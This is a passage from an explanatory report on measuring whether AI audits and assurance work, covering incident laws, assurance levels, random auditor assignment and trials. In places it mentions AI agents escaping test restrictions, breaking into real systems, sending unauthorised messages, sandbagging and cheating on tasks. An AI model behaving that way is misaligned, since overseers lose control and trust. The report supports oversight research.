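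Outsiders could also rerun the tests. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) provides a single command for each stage of its audit, from preparing the data to producing the figures, so that others can regenerate the results. If DeepDelver's account is right, Delve's customers received auditors' conclusions that had been written in advance. That would be much harder to hide if buyers could repeat the tests and compare the results.

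Repeated testing creates problems too. If a company runs 30 tests on each of 12 versions a year, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 18 false alarms a year. Passing a biased model may be a more tempting mistake. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a biased one might fail a test only 70% of the time. A developer who runs that test ten times and reports the best result has a 97% chance of getting at least one pass to report. A developer could also train the model on the test's own questions, which would improve the score without making the model fairer to real applicants.

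The hiring-bias paper recommends having a person review the decisions its test flags, and describes the test's outputs as "evidence for a person, not a verdict". This limits the damage from false alarms, but it doesn't help with biased decisions that the test fails to flag.

Some of the most useful automated tests may check the test environment rather than the model's behaviour. Anthropic writes that careful checks of every route to the internet before its tests began could have helped prevent the incidents. A script could try to reach an outside website from each test machine and cancel the run if it succeeded, regardless of which model was running. This check wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents found their own way around the restrictions.

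## How could AI assurance be designed so that its effect can be measured?

Researchers can rarely compare incidents at certified organisations with those at similar uncertified ones, mainly because nobody kept the right records. AI assurance is new enough to avoid this problem, because regulators, certifiers and insurers could still decide what to record before most certificates are issued.

### A definition that catches more than disasters

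The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also goes by its bill number, SB 315, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers), and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
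- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and catastrophic risk materially rises

The incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' real systems probably wouldn't count, because nobody died or was hurt. The escape of OpenAI's agents might fall under the last heading, but only if someone judged that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of a catastrophe had risen.

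A high reporting threshold makes sense for an emergency agency, but researchers might wait years for a single case. They also need records of smaller events, including what the system did, whether it harmed anyone, whether it was following instructions, and whether it was in a test or in ordinary use. Researchers who disagree about what counts as an AI failure could then use the same records. Companies should also report how much they used the system, so that researchers can calculate how often such events occur relative to use.

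This would mostly require staff time. The strongest objection is that companies that look hardest for incidents will report the most and appear the least safe. Regulators could reduce this problem by not fining companies for minor events they report themselves, as the expert on the electric grid suggested for power companies.

### A register with the failures left in

Measuring the effect of assurance requires a list of who holds which certificate, as well as good incident reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public tracker that would list each AI company's stated policies, applicable regulations, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit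 institute*, 2026).

To be useful for research, the tracker would also need the exact scope and dates of each certificate, and would have to list every audit from the day the audit begins. Researchers could then see when a company had abandoned an audit, for example after bad early results. Under New York's hiring law, by contrast, an employer can see an audit's result before deciding whether to post it.

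A register shouldn't cost much, since IASME already lets customers look up certificates from a scheme that issues nearly 50,000 a year. But companies may avoid voluntary audits if the public can see who failed, and attackers could use the register to choose targets. A regulator could give a company that fails perhaps 90 days to fix the problem, then publish the failure without the details.

### Drawing auditors by lot

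The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for changing how auditors get chosen and paid. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company, and suggest that the money could come from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers or an industry levy. They don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on which works.

In a simple version, companies would pay fixed fees into a pool, and a regulator would pick each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. This would add some administration, but companies already pay for audits.

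Random assignment would also let researchers test whether stricter audits prevent incidents, without leaving any company unaudited. If one auditor fails 30% of its clients and another fails 5%, the difference must come from the auditors or from chance, because neither chose its clients. Researchers could then compare incidents at companies assigned to strict auditors with incidents at companies assigned to lenient ones.

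The main objection to assigning assessors at random is the shortage of experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced models, so a random draw could easily pick the wrong specialist. Random assignment would work better for hiring tools and customer-service agents, which more firms can competently audit.

An oversight body could also repeat some audits without warning. Suppose an auditor has wrongly passed 10 of its 50 clients. If the body re-checks 5 of the 50 at random, it has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the 10. If each re-check costs as much as the original audit, this would add 10% to the total cost. A company might fail a re-check only because it changed something after the audit, so the body should repeat tests on a saved copy of the model that the auditor examined.

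### Linking certificates to insurance claims

Insurers know which customers had losses. If they also recorded which certificates each customer held and when they got them, they could compare claims from certified and uncertified customers. The 92% figure for Cyber Essentials shows why a published comparison should include the number of policies and claims in each group, the size of the companies, and whether both groups bought the same cover. An independent body could match the records so that insurers wouldn't have to show them to competitors.

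However, claims cover only insured harm. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are excluding AI-related harm from their policies while others sell special cover for it, and they want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow. Even with clear policies, an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool may never learn of the bias, and so never file a claim. An insurer that pays at most $10 million for an incident also has little financial reason to care whether the total damage is $20 million or $2 billion.

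### What the new state laws will make public

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act all require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The texts of the California and Illinois laws specify who will see the information. The California column is based on the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal website.

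| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Can the public request the reports? | No | No |
| Yearly summary of incidents | Anonymised and aggregated, from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised and aggregated, first due by 1 January 2029 |
| Who receives the summary | Legislature and governor | Legislature and governor |
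| Independent audit | Not required | Every year from 2028, for large developers |
| What the public sees of the audit | Nothing, as no audit is required | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |

Neither state lists the yearly summary among the records it keeps secret, so the public should be able to get it. The individual reports are harder to get, and even the versions California shares with lawmakers may have parts blacked out (CalMatters, 2025).

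These summaries will help governments notice new dangers, but they won't show whether audits work. The totals are anonymous, so nobody outside government could match an incident to the audit of the developer that had it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and concludes that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

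Illinois could make its data more useful by publishing separate incident totals for 2027 and 2028. Most of its law takes effect a year before the audits begin, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so the state may collect a year of incident reports from before the audits. The first summary could combine the two years, but separate totals would allow at least a crude comparison of reports before and after the audits began.

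The audits resemble SOC 2 in that the company being audited partly sets the standard it is checked against. The Illinois act requires a large developer to write its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that framework and with the act's other requirements. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though the payment can't depend on the result and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

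The published report must name the people involved, describe the methods and list significant departures from the requirements. That is far more than the public learns from a SOC 2 report. But the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, and may forbid auditors from copying documents or taking notes, which would make it hard for a second auditor to repeat the work.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 shows that California considered yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

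### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. That would have brought the places where the 2026 agent incidents began into scope. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can't detect | Rough cost |
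|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Most of what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Problems outside the sample; hidden training of models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
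| AAL-4 | That well-studied encryption methods are sound | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all developers of advanced models and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as impossible. The costs are rough estimates.

A company like the one in DeepDelver's account, whose documents described backups that didn't exist, might well pass an AAL-1 audit. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to discover that the backups were missing, because AAL-2 conclusions have to be based mainly on direct evidence.

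The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not safety. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company follows an ineffective policy. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, raises the related objection that outside testing alone won't make the most advanced models safe.

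AVERI runs pilots, though Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it isn't trying to become a large audit firm. In August 2026 it reported a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides approved the code before the encrypted questions and weights went into a protected part of Google's hardware. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

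The method prevents a developer from training its model on the test questions, which would otherwise be a serious weakness of repeated testing. But AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no safety score, so the pilot shows only that such a test is possible.

### Laws that wait for the software

Some legal scholars expect AI to make compliance so cheap that governments could regulate more without burdening companies. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that the cost will fall to almost nothing. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automation will become the only feasible way to comply with AI rules.

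In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) are more cautious about costs. They propose an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a law restricting the export of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the government finds that a tool can identify such models for at most $10,000 per model, missing no more than 1% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging no more than 1% of the others.

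Those error limits are a real strength, since few compliance products come with any. But someone has to check them. Suppose the government wants to be 95% sure that the tool misses at most 1% of dangerous models. Even if the tool makes no mistakes in the trial, it has to get this many dangerous models right in a row:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 299$$

Nobody has 299 independent models known to be this dangerous, so the government would have to test the tool on substitutes, such as models that help with a harmless but similar task. It would then have to assume that the tool's error rate is the same on dangerous models.

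O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge another risk, that the dangerous models could arrive before the tool does, in which case the law would have no effect when people most needed it.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that companies that properly use an approved tool could face fewer inspections, or that courts could presume they had complied unless someone showed otherwise. Both ideas assume that the tool makes companies safer in practice and that companies give it honest data. They would deny the benefit to companies that mislead the tool. But LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, their companion article, says regulated companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data, and software could submit it faster.

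A regulator would also rely on inspections to discover that an approved tool doesn't work. A regulator that wants to reward the tool's users with fewer inspections should still inspect a random sample of them, and an equal share of non-users, in the same way.

### A trial with 3,200 companies

Thousands of ordinary companies use AI to screen job applicants or answer customers. A government or large insurer could run a randomised trial with them in four steps:

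1. Recruit 3,200 companies that want an AI compliance tool, and draw lots. Half get it now and half get it in a year.
2. Ask all of them every month about the same few events, which a company can hardly overlook. Examples are an AI agent making a payment nobody approved, or a company having to switch off an AI system because of a fault.
3. Choose 400 companies from each group at random and test their AI systems from outside, as a customer would, with their permission.
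4. Tell a company about any serious fault at once, then retest until it has fixed the fault.

The figure of 3,200 is just above the minimum calculated earlier for detecting a fall in the yearly incident rate from 3% to 1.5%. Nobody knows the real rate for AI incidents, so a small pilot should come first.

The outside tests would give useful results much sooner. If 30% of the companies waiting for the tool and 20% of those using it had a serious fault, 290 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers could also time the repair of about 200 faults. Comparing repair times between the groups could be misleading, though, because the tool may already have helped its users fix the easy faults, leaving the harder ones for the researchers to find.

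Only 800 companies get the outside tests because a warning from the researchers might prevent an incident at a company without the tool and so hide part of the tool's effect. At an invented price of $10,000 a year, the extra year of licences for 1,600 companies would cost $16 million. A vendor confident in its product might provide them free, but it should have no say in the analysis.

Some companies waiting for the tool will buy another one in the meantime. If a fifth of them do, and those tools work equally well, the trial would need about 4,500 companies. A more serious problem is that AI products change quickly, so the trial might measure the effect of a tool nobody sells any more. This is a good reason to publish the results on faults and repairs after a few months, without waiting for the incident count.

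### Too few developers to compare

The Illinois audits apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose ten companies qualify and five are chosen at random for audits. If the audits had no effect and three of the ten companies had serious incidents, there would still be an 8% chance that all three were in the unaudited group, which would make the audits look very effective. Illinois won't have an unaudited group for comparison, because the law covers every large developer.

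*Near misses*, events in which something went wrong without causing serious harm, are more common than disasters. One example is the OpenAI agents' unauthorised messages in May 2026. An investigator could record where each near miss started, what stopped it, and whether the last audit had examined that part of the company. With a hundred such reports, researchers could estimate the share of incidents that the audited controls could affect, which is *a* in the earlier formula. The number of near misses is much less informative, because better monitoring raises it.

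*Planted faults* test the auditor directly. With the agreement of a few senior people, an oversight body could hide harmless faults in a company before an audit and see which ones the auditor finds. It might create an account for an employee who doesn't exist, or alter one result in a test log. It could also give a junior employee a realistic warning about an AI agent and check whether the warning reaches the people in charge. OpenAI's process failed at roughly this step. An auditor who finds 16 of 20 planted faults has an estimated detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 56% to 94%, so the body would need to combine results from several audits. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones.

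Researchers already test AI auditors in a similar way. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models on records of AI agents at work in which human reviewers had labelled the misbehaviour. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides how capable it is. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told the agents to do it.

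If 50 of 10,000 records contain sandbagging, an auditor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate finds 40 of them and raises about 500 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable for catching nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Their usefulness for estimation depends on how common the misbehaviour is. If a fifth of agents misbehave, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate hardly changes the estimate. If one in 200 does, and the false alarm rate is really 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would be more than twice the true figure.

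The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to rely on AI auditors. The evaluation organisation METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to read about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR warned that the analysis from one of the AI models it used often reflected the viewpoint of the agent under review uncritically.

*Repeat audits* can show how much auditors miss even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose two auditors examine the same company without talking to each other. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, so a reasonable guess is that the second auditor finds half of all faults:

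$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together they found 16, so about 4 probably remain. A second AAL-1 audit would cost several hundred thousand dollars, which a company with $500 million in revenue could afford.

The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for every auditor to find. All six payment card scanners missed the same two flaws in the artificial shop. Comparing the scanners' lists would not have revealed these flaws, which the researchers knew about only because they had planted them.
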